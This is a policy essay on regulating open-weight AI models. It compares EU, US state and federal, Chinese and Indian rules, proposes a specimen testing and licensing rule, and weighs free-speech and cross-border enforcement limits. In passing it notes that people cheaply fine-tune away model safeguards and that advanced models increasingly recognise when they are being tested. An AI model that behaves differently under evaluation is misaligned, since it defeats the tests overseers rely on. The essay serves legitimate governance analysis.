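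SB 53 doesn't define when a model is too dangerous to release. A company could disclose a serious risk, explain why it accepts that risk and release the weights. The revenue test is also more likely to cover closed companies than open ones, because a developer that gives its best model away may earn far less than $500 million from it.

After amendments, New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and doesn't exempt open-weight models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and as of December 2026 companies are preparing to comply.

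### Limits on government purchasing

American governments have been more willing to restrict what their own staff use. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state devices. The federal defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to keep AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, off Pentagon systems. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI on defence work.

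These measures deal with different risks. An app on an official's phone can send data to a server in China, and banning the app prevents that. DeepSeek's weights running on an American server send nothing to DeepSeek, though they could still contain biases or hidden flaws. The defence rule is stricter because it covers the AI itself. It is also harder to apply, because a renamed Chinese model is difficult to recognise, so a purchasing officer would have to ask what a product is built on and trust the answer.

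Purchasing rules don't stop a private company from using the same weights, and they do nothing about misuse by criminals. Their advantage is that a government can enforce them through its own contracts.

### China: rules for services and political control of releases

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. According to Özcan and colleagues, the measures apply to both open and closed models and deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, giving less attention to testing for unexpected dangerous behaviour.

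China's measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't cover an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Uploading weights to an American website is therefore not obviously regulated, but a company that downloads them and runs a public chatbot in Shanghai is. Moonshot and Z.AI must comply anyway because they run public services in China.

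China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, addresses open releases directly. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, the standards committee responsible for the framework, wants developers and open-source communities to work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who has which security obligations. Western rules mostly ignore these communities, even though the communities host and modify the models. But TC260's advice is only a recommendation, and a list of prohibited uses won't deter someone who intends to violate it.

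Chinese leaders almost always call for both openness and control when they discuss open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 encouraged open source and then called for "security and controllability". The 2023 measures likewise commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control, although foreign commentators who quoted only Xi's encouragement of open source concluded that it had.

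Webster also infers that officials presumably didn't consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because Beijing could have stopped the companies from publishing the weights, by legal or other means, and didn't. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because going online in China involves identity checks and surveillance, and the models have some political discipline built in. He finds it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change their minds.

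This discretion makes the Chinese position hard to compare with the others. A developer in Europe can look up a threshold and estimate whether its model exceeds it. China imposes fewer written duties on developers that publish weights, but the government could stop their next release without having announced a threshold.

### India: labelling duties on services

More than 80 countries had advanced AI strategies or legislation by mid-2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, and most developing countries focus on using AI for development. India has adopted binding rules without passing a general AI law, and its government guidelines from November 2025 recommended relying on existing legislation for the time being.

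In February 2026 India amended its rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks. A service that lets people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and, where technically feasible, embed information that helps trace them. Large social networks must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers.

India's rules neither exempt open-weight models nor impose special duties on them. A company that builds an image service on an open-weight model has to label the output, just as it would with a closed one. Somebody who runs the same model at home isn't operating a service, so nobody is responsible for adding the label. Developers can't easily fix this because, as Tse and colleagues explain, people can run an open-weight model without labelling software and can remove marks built into the weights. India's approach leaves local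 companies free to adapt open models, which matters for India's aim of building its own AI industry, but it relies on social networks to catch unlabelled content.

### How the rules compare

| Framework | Trigger | Main duties | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Partly exempt if the licence qualifies | In force; fines possible since August |
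| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption | In force; fines possible since August |
| US federal review | "State-of-the-art" hacking ability | Voluntary testing before release | Reportedly excluded | In use; text unpublished as of September |
| California | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports, incident reports, safety framework | No exemption | In force |
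| New York | Similar to California | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | No exemption | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US defence purchasing | AI from DeepSeek or High-Flyer | Removal from Pentagon systems, limits on contractors | Covered | In force |
| China, 2023 measures | A public service in mainland China | Content controls; security assessment and registration for influential services | No exemption, but publication alone is not clearly covered | In force |
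| India, 2026 amendment | An online service that creates or carries synthetic media | Labels and traceable information | No special treatment | In force |

Of these frameworks, only the US federal review is triggered by a dangerous capability, and it excludes open-weight models. The EU and the two states start from computing power, which is easier to check but is a poor indicator of whether a model can attack a company network. The EU can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, but it has to notice the model in time.

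None of these rules deals well with a person who cheaply removes a model's safeguards and posts the result. In the EU, such a person almost never counts as a provider. California's law targets companies that train very large models, and China's measures apply only if the person offers a public service there. Criminal law may punish an attack that follows, but it won't remove the modified model from circulation. None of these frameworks requires hosting platforms to test what people upload, although TC260 at least recognises in its advice that they have a role.

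The frameworks are also vague about what should happen when testing reveals a serious problem. The European Commission can restrict a model or demand changes, but the Act sets no level of hacking or biological ability at which a developer must keep the weights private. California leaves that judgement to the developer. A company that finds a serious problem shortly before release must therefore decide for itself whether the law requires it to stop the release.

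## How could a rule on open weights be written?

A workable rule would use training compute to decide which models need testing. Developers could publish a model's weights only if its dangerous abilities stayed below a fixed level after an expert team had tried to elicit them. Every part of such a rule can fail, and American courts might strike down any law that requires developers to get permission before publishing.

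### Which models should it cover?

Nobody could seriously test every model people upload. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. A drafter can limit which models a rule covers by training compute, by measured ability, or by comparison with models already available.

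A threshold based on training compute is the easiest to apply. The developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model, an auditor can compare it with the chips and electricity used, and a small developer can see at once that it is exempt. But the figure may not reflect abilities that a model gained in later training, as GLM-5.3 did, or learned from a larger model's outputs.

A rule based on a model's measured abilities would target the danger more directly, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires a test. A short public screening test would mostly solve this problem, although a developer could learn to make its model score just below the threshold.

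The comparison with other models has a longer history in American policy. In 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, proposed that the government collect evidence on open models, compare it with set thresholds and act when the risk became significant enough. One of the things it wanted officials to track was the gap between open and proprietary models. Tse and colleagues now scale the scrutiny to that gap:

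- A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring.
- A release that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance.
- A release well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry.

Giving light treatment to models "well below the frontier" is a sensible use of testers' time, but it is a poor way to decide which models are safe, because the frontier moves. Suppose an open-weight model can take over a company's network. If closed models improve quickly, that model will soon qualify for light treatment, even though the network is no safer.

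The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's proposals, also thinks that what matters most is how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier. But it adds that the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently exceed human experts at offensive hacking. Human ability is a better basis for a law because it changes more slowly than the frontier, which advances every four months.

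So compute and a screening test should determine who enters the system, and an absolute level of ability should determine who may publish. The comparison with other models is still useful for the narrower purpose of not holding back a model when an equally dangerous one is already public.

The drafter also has to list the dangerous fields, and the obvious ones are hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Tse and colleagues left loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. A rule on open weights can leave it out too, and legislators can deal with it in a law that covers all advanced models.

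### What should the test measure?

The law should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled user could turn it into, since outsiders will be able to use the modified version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

How capable a modifier should the tester imitate? Tse and colleagues describe four groups:

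| Group | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and copy published tricks for getting round its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build the model into an agent |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on money, computing power and private data comparable to the developer's |

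The test should assume at least a professional team, even though the first two groups contain nearly everyone. Publishing the weights makes them available to all four groups at once, and ordinary users can download whatever a professional team shares.

Testing fine-tuned versions alone isn't enough either. Tse and colleagues also list editing particular weights, compressing the model and merging it with another as possible modifications. The evaluator should have the full weights, partly because advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. With the weights, the evaluator can train a model to perform as well as it can on a dangerous task instead of assuming it already does.

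A practical statute would state how much money, time and data an evaluator may use when trying to extract a dangerous ability from a model. Wallace and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tested gpt-oss, supposing an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. With the budget fixed, two laboratories could repeat the test, and a court could tell whether the evaluator had done it properly. The statute couldn't sensibly require proof that nobody could ever extract a dangerous ability. As *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains, testers can't be certain that they have drawn out everything a model can do, so their results only approximate the worst case.

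The budget will go out of date as computing gets cheaper and attackers find better methods. A model that passes a $2 million test this year might fail one at the same price in 2028, when its weights have already been widely copied. The pass mark needs some margin for this.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that all of this singles out open models for a weakness they share with closed ones. It cites Qi and colleagues, who broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. That is a good reason to test a closed model with its fine-tuning service switched on, if customers can use it, but not to test open-weight models less, since OpenAI could close the service the next day.

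Hardly any developers do this kind of testing now. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They found all four practices in one family and none in most families.

In the EU, a testing rule must also satisfy the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its aim and impose no more burden than necessary. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) takes this to mean that a regulator should choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Nobody can apply that principle without better data, so the paper asks researchers to record what each evaluation costs and how much it reveals. An expensive fine-tuning attack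 is easy to justify for a model near the frontier but very hard to justify for a small one.

### Who should run it?

OpenAI ran the tests on gpt-oss itself, and outsiders reviewed its method. One reviewer, the independent evaluator METR (2025), did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. Outside review of this kind can catch flaws in the tests, but the company still decides how to act on the results.

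The alternatives are private assessors and a government body. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, considered both in its comments on a proposed framework that would make testing by CAISI mandatory before release. The framework assumes an industry of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. The institute thinks a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to test.

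Open weights add to the testing workload, but perhaps not by much. Paskov and colleagues' 37 model families came out over 16 months, a little more than two a month, and most would never reach a sensible threshold. For open weights, government testing looks like a better choice than private assessment. Closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, and a private assessor would probably depend on those companies for most of its income. If a country uses private assessors, the regulator should assign them and collect the fees.

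The Institute for Security and Technology also identified a flaw in the framework. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be almost meaningless if the agency were understaffed. This would matter more for open weights than for closed models, which a company can still withdraw if a late test shows they are dangerous.

### How should a result become a decision?

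Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has modified maliciously | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, admits only approved users, or offers an interface while it evaluates publication |
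| Red | The model crosses a "red line" in a field such as hacking or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

They want an open-weight model to leave the green zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable misusers to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publication worsens the first three because the developer can't control the setting, every group of attackers gets a copy, and fine-tuning may bring out abilities that the released version doesn't display. Publication can also help society withstand the harm, because defenders get the model too, but only if they adapt faster than attackers do.

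Suppose, for example, that regulators consider a closed model unacceptable once it scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills. If an open-weight model scores 50 as released, and a professional team can raise that to 60 by fine-tuning it, regulators would have to set the limit for open-weight models at 50 on release to treat the two equally.

A drafter could easily apply this adjustment twice. If the law already requires testing the model after fine-tuning, the score of 60 includes the extra ten points, and lowering the limit to 50 would count them again. A smaller reduction would still be right, because the developer can't ban an abusive user or repair the model later.

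The zones would also be difficult to turn into law, because Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and give no numbers for open-weight models. A company can decide this way, but a developer subject to a statute needs to know in advance where the line is, and a court needs a standard to check the regulator's decision against.

Societal resilience is also hard to use in a rule, because it differs between countries and open weights are available in all of them. A regulator in Brussels would naturally consider how well European hospitals can fend off an attack, but a hospital in Lagos would face the same attackers with fewer staff.

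The yellow zone is the least settled of the three because its controls end when the developer publishes the weights. The law should therefore specify what must happen during the delay, such as giving defenders access and software makers a chance to issue fixes. Otherwise a developer could comply just by waiting.

### Who has duties after publication?

Documentation is the simplest duty to write, and developers already do some of it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, and 75.2 per cent included some safety information. Much of it was too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" with no description of any testing. Popular models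 were no better documented than obscure ones, so market pressure evidently doesn't fix the problem. The paper proposes a standard safety card that would list the models and synthetic data used to make the new model, explain how the developer trained it to refuse requests, and report how well those refusals hold up under attack.

Only 21.2 per cent of the models had a use policy setting out forbidden purposes, and even these policies are weak. About 61 per cent of the models came with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow any use and so conflict with a list of prohibitions. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user never agreed to and could only have found by following a link. Copyright, on which these licences depend, may not protect weights at all. A legislator who wants to forbid a use should do so in law instead of relying on the developer's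 licence.

**Incident reporting** has to be based on what the developer can know, such as abuse of its own hosted service and reports from outsiders. Tse and colleagues also suggest using indirect signals, such as publicly posted modified versions of the model and patterns of abuse on comparable closed models. Reports should also go to the developers of closed models because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

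**Modifiers** should have duties if they set out to make a model more dangerous and then publish the result, but not if they weaken a safeguard by accident. This trigger would be better than the EU's, which depends on how much computing a modification takes. Removing safeguards takes little computing, so the EU's rule misses it. Purpose is sometimes hard to prove, but people who strip out refusals often advertise the fact, because that is why others download the model. If the original test was thorough, these duties matter only for yellow-zone models, since a green rating already means that the risk would be acceptable with the safeguards gone.

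**Hosting platforms** could in principle check users' identities and watch for abuse, which a developer can no longer do once it has released a model's weights. Tse and colleagues see platforms as one of the main remaining points of control. But Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that violate their own policies. Platforms could not meet a duty to test every upload, because there are too many. They can reasonably compare uploads with a list of prohibited models and remove copies that are reported to them. Exact copies are easy to match. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified model back to its original, but a determined uploader can defeat them.

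### What should a safe harbour protect?

A safe harbour shields a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* made the best-known proposal of this kind for open weights. It would protect laboratories from liability under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, but not from liability for misuse of their models. Leading laboratories want permission to work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. To claim this protection, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

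The laboratories do seem to want what the bargain would give them. An article in Just Security reports that laboratory employees often blame the lack of cooperation on security on company lawyers' fear of antitrust law. Federal agencies added to the legal uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The Manhattan Institute's idea is attractive because it would increase both the supply and the testing of open models, on a schedule developers could plan around. But a release deadline would put pressure on both the laboratory and the evaluator to find that the model passes. The law should let a laboratory miss a date without losing its antitrust protection if the model fails the evaluation. The arrangement also wouldn't influence Chinese developers, who don't need that protection.

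A rule would also have to settle who is liable when someone misuses published weights. If developers were liable for every misuse, few would publish weights, so the law would amount to a ban. If they had complete immunity, they would lose a good reason to test carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop of the testing framework, but also as the hardest part to define.

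A middle course is to let courts treat compliance with the testing rule as evidence of reasonable care, unless the developer concealed a bad result. Victims would still have trouble getting compensation, because they would have to show which model the attacker used and because a catastrophic attack could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for. Liability can therefore support testing before publication but can't replace it.

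### Can the United States require a licence to publish?

A law that requires official permission to publish is called a prior restraint, and American courts are more hostile to it than to almost any other limit on speech. A rule that blocks publication of weights until an agency approves looks a lot like a prior restraint, but whether it is one depends mainly on whether weights are speech.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) makes a strong free-speech case for AI. He relies first on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. He also argues that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. But his argument is about what models produce, and it applies less directly to weights, which nobody reads to learn what their developer thinks.

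Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of federal appeals judges found that export-licensing rules for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel stressed that it was not protecting all software, and the court later withdrew the opinion, so the case settled little. By the panel's reasoning, readable training code has a better claim to protection than model weights, which are a file of three trillion numbers.

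Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but says that any licensing regime "should be built with First Amendment protections regardless". This is good advice because, although the protections would slow the process somewhat, a single adverse ruling could leave the country with no rule at all without them.

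The standard procedural protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship:

1. The censor may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period before a court considers the matter.
2. The court must decide promptly.
3. The censor, and not the publisher, must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The licensing standard must also be definite enough that officials can't refuse a license arbitrarily. A standard based on a model's measured hacking ability would meet this requirement, but a vague "public interest" test would not. A rule that considered a model's political opinions would be much harder to defend.

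The third protection conflicts with a popular idea in AI policy, that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. Özcan and colleagues, for example, want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Under *Freedman*, the government would have to show that the model is dangerous, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the weights. That default is uncomfortable because nobody can undo a release. The remedy is to give the agency enough staff to meet its deadlines.

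Even a duty to disclose may be challenged in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment, and they call California an early test case. The Manhattan Institute's trade is probably legally safer than either kind of mandate, because a laboratory that dislikes the conditions can decline the benefit.

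### A specimen rule

The following text is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. The numbers are there to make the rule concrete enough to test.

> 1. **Scope.** This rule applies to anyone who intends to publish a model's weights if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. It also applies above 10²³ operations if the model reaches a set score on a short public screening test for hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. A developer that trains its own earlier model further must count all the training together. Anyone else who modifies a published model counts only their own training.
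> 2. **Test.** The regulator's evaluator receives the full weights and has 30 days to test the model. The evaluator may spend up to $2 million on modifying the model to make it as capable as possible in the three fields, and must test it with search and other tools.
> 3. **Lines.** The regulator publishes a yellow and a red line for each field in advance. In hacking, a model is yellow if it takes over a simulated, undefended company network in at least 10 of 100 runs, and red if it does so in at least 50.
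> 4. **Decision.** The developer may publish a green model at once. It may publish a yellow model after giving vetted defenders access for 90 days. It may not publish a red model.
> 5. **Comparison.** The 90-day wait does not apply if an open-weight model with an equal or higher test result has been public for at least 90 days. This exception never applies to a red model.
> 6. **Court review.** Within 14 days of a red result, the regulator must ask a court to confirm it, and must prove its case. The court must rule within 30 days. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer may publish. A developer may challenge a yellow result in the same court.
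> 7. **After publication.** The developer must publish the test results and the model's origins, and report serious harm within 72 hours of learning of it. Anyone who publishes a modified model must name the original. Anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a yellow model, or increases a listed ability in any model, must submit it for testing before publishing it. Hosting platforms must remove prohibited models within 24 hours of notice.
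> 8. **Liability.** A court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, unless the developer concealed a result.
> 9. **Review.** The regulator must review the lines every six months. It may raise a line because defences have improved, but not merely because more models have crossed it.

The last clause is meant to stop a series of small increases from raising the limit. Clause 5 has the same purpose, since it lets a developer match an existing model but not exceed it. A red result would delay publication for at most 74 days before a court ruled.

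### How the rule treats three models

**A farm-advice model in a local language.** Suppose Malawi's agriculture ministry takes a published model with 8 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of farming advice in Chichewa. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸

This is about 40,000 times below the lower threshold. The ministry only has to name the original model, and it can work that out without a lawyer. That is clearly the right result for weapons. It does nothing about the most likely harm, the model recommending the wrong dose of pesticide, but ordinary product-safety and agricultural rules are better suited to that.

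The outcome under the rule is less certain if a company trains a larger farming model from scratch and exceeds 10²³ operations. A good farming model knows a lot about toxic chemicals and livestock diseases, so the knowledge that makes it useful might also bring it to the screening mark. The company would then have to pay for a $2 million test, which could cost more than training the model. A cheaper second screening, with questions that separate treating a disease from spreading one, would avoid most such cases.

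**Suppose an open model matches a closed one from seven months earlier.** Seven months is the upper end of AISI's July estimate of the lag in hacking ability, so this is roughly the normal position of a leading open-weight model. A purely relative rule might treat it lightly. The specimen rule classifies it by the network test, regardless of the lag. If the model takes over the network in 40 per cent of attempts, it is classified as yellow and the developer has to wait 90 days.

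If a test has too few runs, a model can reach or miss the red line by luck. With ten runs and a red line at five successes, a model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach the line about 37 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would stay below it about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 runs and a line at 50, the model with the 40 per cent rate would reach it about 3 per cent of the time. A full run with GLM-5.2 was estimated to cost $46, so 100 runs would cost $4,600, which is trivial compared with the cost of the rest of the test.

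More runs don't remove the evaluator's influence. A better fine-tuning team might raise the same model's score from 40 to 50 per cent and turn a 90-day delay into a prohibition. The developer could fairly complain that its result depended on which team the regulator sent.

The comparison clause can also make an American developer wait when criminals already have an equally capable model. This happens if a Chinese laboratory published one last week, whereas the American developer could publish at once if the Chinese model had come out 91 days ago. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or else cede the field to China, whose laboratories already make most of the capable ones. A rule that delays the more careful developer works against that aim. Dropping the 90-day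 condition would fix this case, but then one reckless release would immediately cancel the waiting period for everyone else.

**An open model ahead of every closed one in a dangerous field.** The specimen rule wouldn't necessarily rate this model red, since the best model in a field where all models are still weak may be harmless. The rule might pass it as green after 30 days, while Tse and colleagues would give it the most intensive scrutiny because it is ahead. Their approach is better here. Nobody has experience of what such a model does in the world, so the rule should probably allow a longer test for any model that sets a record in a listed field.

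The rule rightly forbids publishing a model that crosses the red line, but proving the case is hard. If a model completes every task, the evaluator learns that it is over the line but not how far over. Defenders have had no earlier closed model to prepare with. The regulator has 14 days to bring its evidence to court, and it may not be able to show that evidence in public. Some of the hearing would then have to be secret, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the regulator was protecting the public or its own reputation.

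It is also unclear how the prohibition would end. Clause 9 lets the regulator raise a line only when defences improve. Defences against hacking might improve within a year or two, but defences in biology take much longer to build, so the weights might stay private for a decade.

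## Can a rule on open weights be enforced across borders?

A government can enforce a rule on open weights against developers, hosting platforms and cloud companies within its reach, but can do very little about a person who already has a copy. The best time to act is before publication, but usually only the developer's own government can stop a release then. Chinese laboratories make most of the capable open-weight models, so American and European governments can regulate many of the important releases only indirectly.

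### Following the file

Z.AI, a Chinese company, published GLM-5.3 on an American platform. The Chinese government could have stopped it from releasing the weights, as Webster says of Chinese developers in general. The US and the EU could only threaten the company's business in their own markets. A developer can exclude a market in its licence and publish the weights anyway. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models, for example, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but it couldn't keep the files out of Europe.

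Hugging Face is an American company and has to obey American courts. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that the company removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, citing the licence of the underlying project. If Hugging Face deleted GLM-5.3, a determined user could still look on ModelScope, Alibaba's platform in China, or on a file-sharing network that no company runs. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them as a torrent within about a week.

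Most people who want to run a very large model need a cloud service, because the hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A cloud company knows who pays for its service and must obey the law both where it is based and where its data centres are. But it doesn't normally inspect the files that customers load onto a rented machine. A customer who loses an account can rent from a company in another country or use a compressed version of the model that needs less hardware.

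Once a model's weights are on a private computer, a regulator has almost nobody left to give orders to. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and can be downloaded in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The police would need a reason to search the computer and the legal power to do so. An attacker in a country that refuses to cooperate has little to fear from a foreign law.

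### What the United States has enacted

American officials have discussed nearly every possible instrument but have enacted only a few. The table shows the federal position in early December 2026, excluding the limits on government purchasing.

| Instrument | Enacted | Only reported or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | A January 2025 rule on some closed weights, withdrawn in May 2025 | Controls on published weights |
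| Sanctions on developers | Zhipu on the Entity List since January 2025 | Listing Moonshot and DeepSeek; Treasury sanctions |
| Liability for hosts | Nothing specific to weights | An executive order covering hosts of Chinese models |
| Download ban | None | A ban on models that fail a safety test |
| Chip controls | Licences for Chinese companies' large-scale use of American chips abroad, since 19 November 2026 | Controls built into the chips |
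| Action against distillation | No Entity List additions for it by mid-October | Sanctions on companies accused of it |

**Export controls.** The January 2025 rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A LessWrong post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule left out published weights. An export licence depends on who will receive the goods, but anyone can download published weights. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would end open access by making developers check every customer's identity, and would do little about misuse at home. The rule also limited how much computing power many countries could buy. The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

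Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right points. For a closed model, the obvious point is the company that runs it. When the department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, the company could switch them off. Once weights are published, the remaining points are the chips and services that people need to train and run models.

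**Sanctions on developers.** Putting a company on the Entity List doesn't stop anyone from downloading its weights. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is the best test so far. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, citing Chinese military modernisation. Zhipu has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though the listing may have made training harder.

Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* in June that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting the firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 launched in July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that new listings seemed certain. By mid-October, the US had still not blacklisted any firms for distillation.

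Treasury sanctions would go further, because Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company. Hugging Face would probably have to close the developer's account, and American customers would have to stop paying for the developer's interface. But anyone else could still upload a copy of the weights.

### Liability for hosts and bans on downloads

According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Host liability is the most practical way to regulate published weights, because hosts have money, lawyers and staff who can delete a file. But basing liability on a model's country of origin is a mistake, because a host would be liable for a harmless translation model from Hangzhou but not for a dangerous model from California.

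The 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a better version of such a rule, under which commercial distributors would be liable for foreseeable harms whatever the model's origin. The proposal draws on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It might therefore apply to a cloud company that sells access to a model, but probably not to a volunteer who posts a copy. Stout, who wants the United States to abandon export controls, also thinks companies that provide access are often in the best position to act.

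Heavy liability would give hosts a reason to drop open models altogether, since they earn little from each one. The specimen rule would mostly avoid this by requiring hosts only to remove prohibited models after notice.

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety test, and rejects the objection that criminals would download them elsewhere. He argues that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the large American clouds, and would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards. He compares the objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments also outlaw child sexual abuse material even though enforcement is imperfect.

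The comparison with guns is weak because somebody has to make and smuggle each gun, whereas one copy of a model can supply every criminal who wants it at almost no cost. Child sexual abuse material is a closer parallel because it also spreads as files, but nearly every country bans it and nobody has a legitimate commercial use for it. Many companies would want a powerful open model, and some governments would encourage them to use it. MacCarthy's ban would still deter ordinary companies and casual misusers, but it would do much less to stop professional gangs. He acknowledges that offshore facilities and users are the real enforcement problem.

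An American download ban might also be illegal, as Sharma notes. The free-speech objections to licensing publication would apply to it too. Another obstacle is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block the import of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they halted an attempted ban on TikTok. No court has settled whether model weights count as informational materials.

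### Chips and distillation

Chip controls and defences against distillation can slow the development of the next model, but they don't affect weights that are already public. The American rule of 19 November uses licence requirements to target Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import.

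The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has the best early evidence of an effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion weights, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. The new computing rule could delay the launch until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The missed release date is easy to check, but these accounts come from unnamed people, and companies under sanctions pressure may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage.

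Before these reports, Dean Ball of OpenAI and Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, as Uren reported in July. The delay at Z.AI doesn't contradict them, because losing access to another model's answers can slow a developer down even if those answers account for only part of its success.

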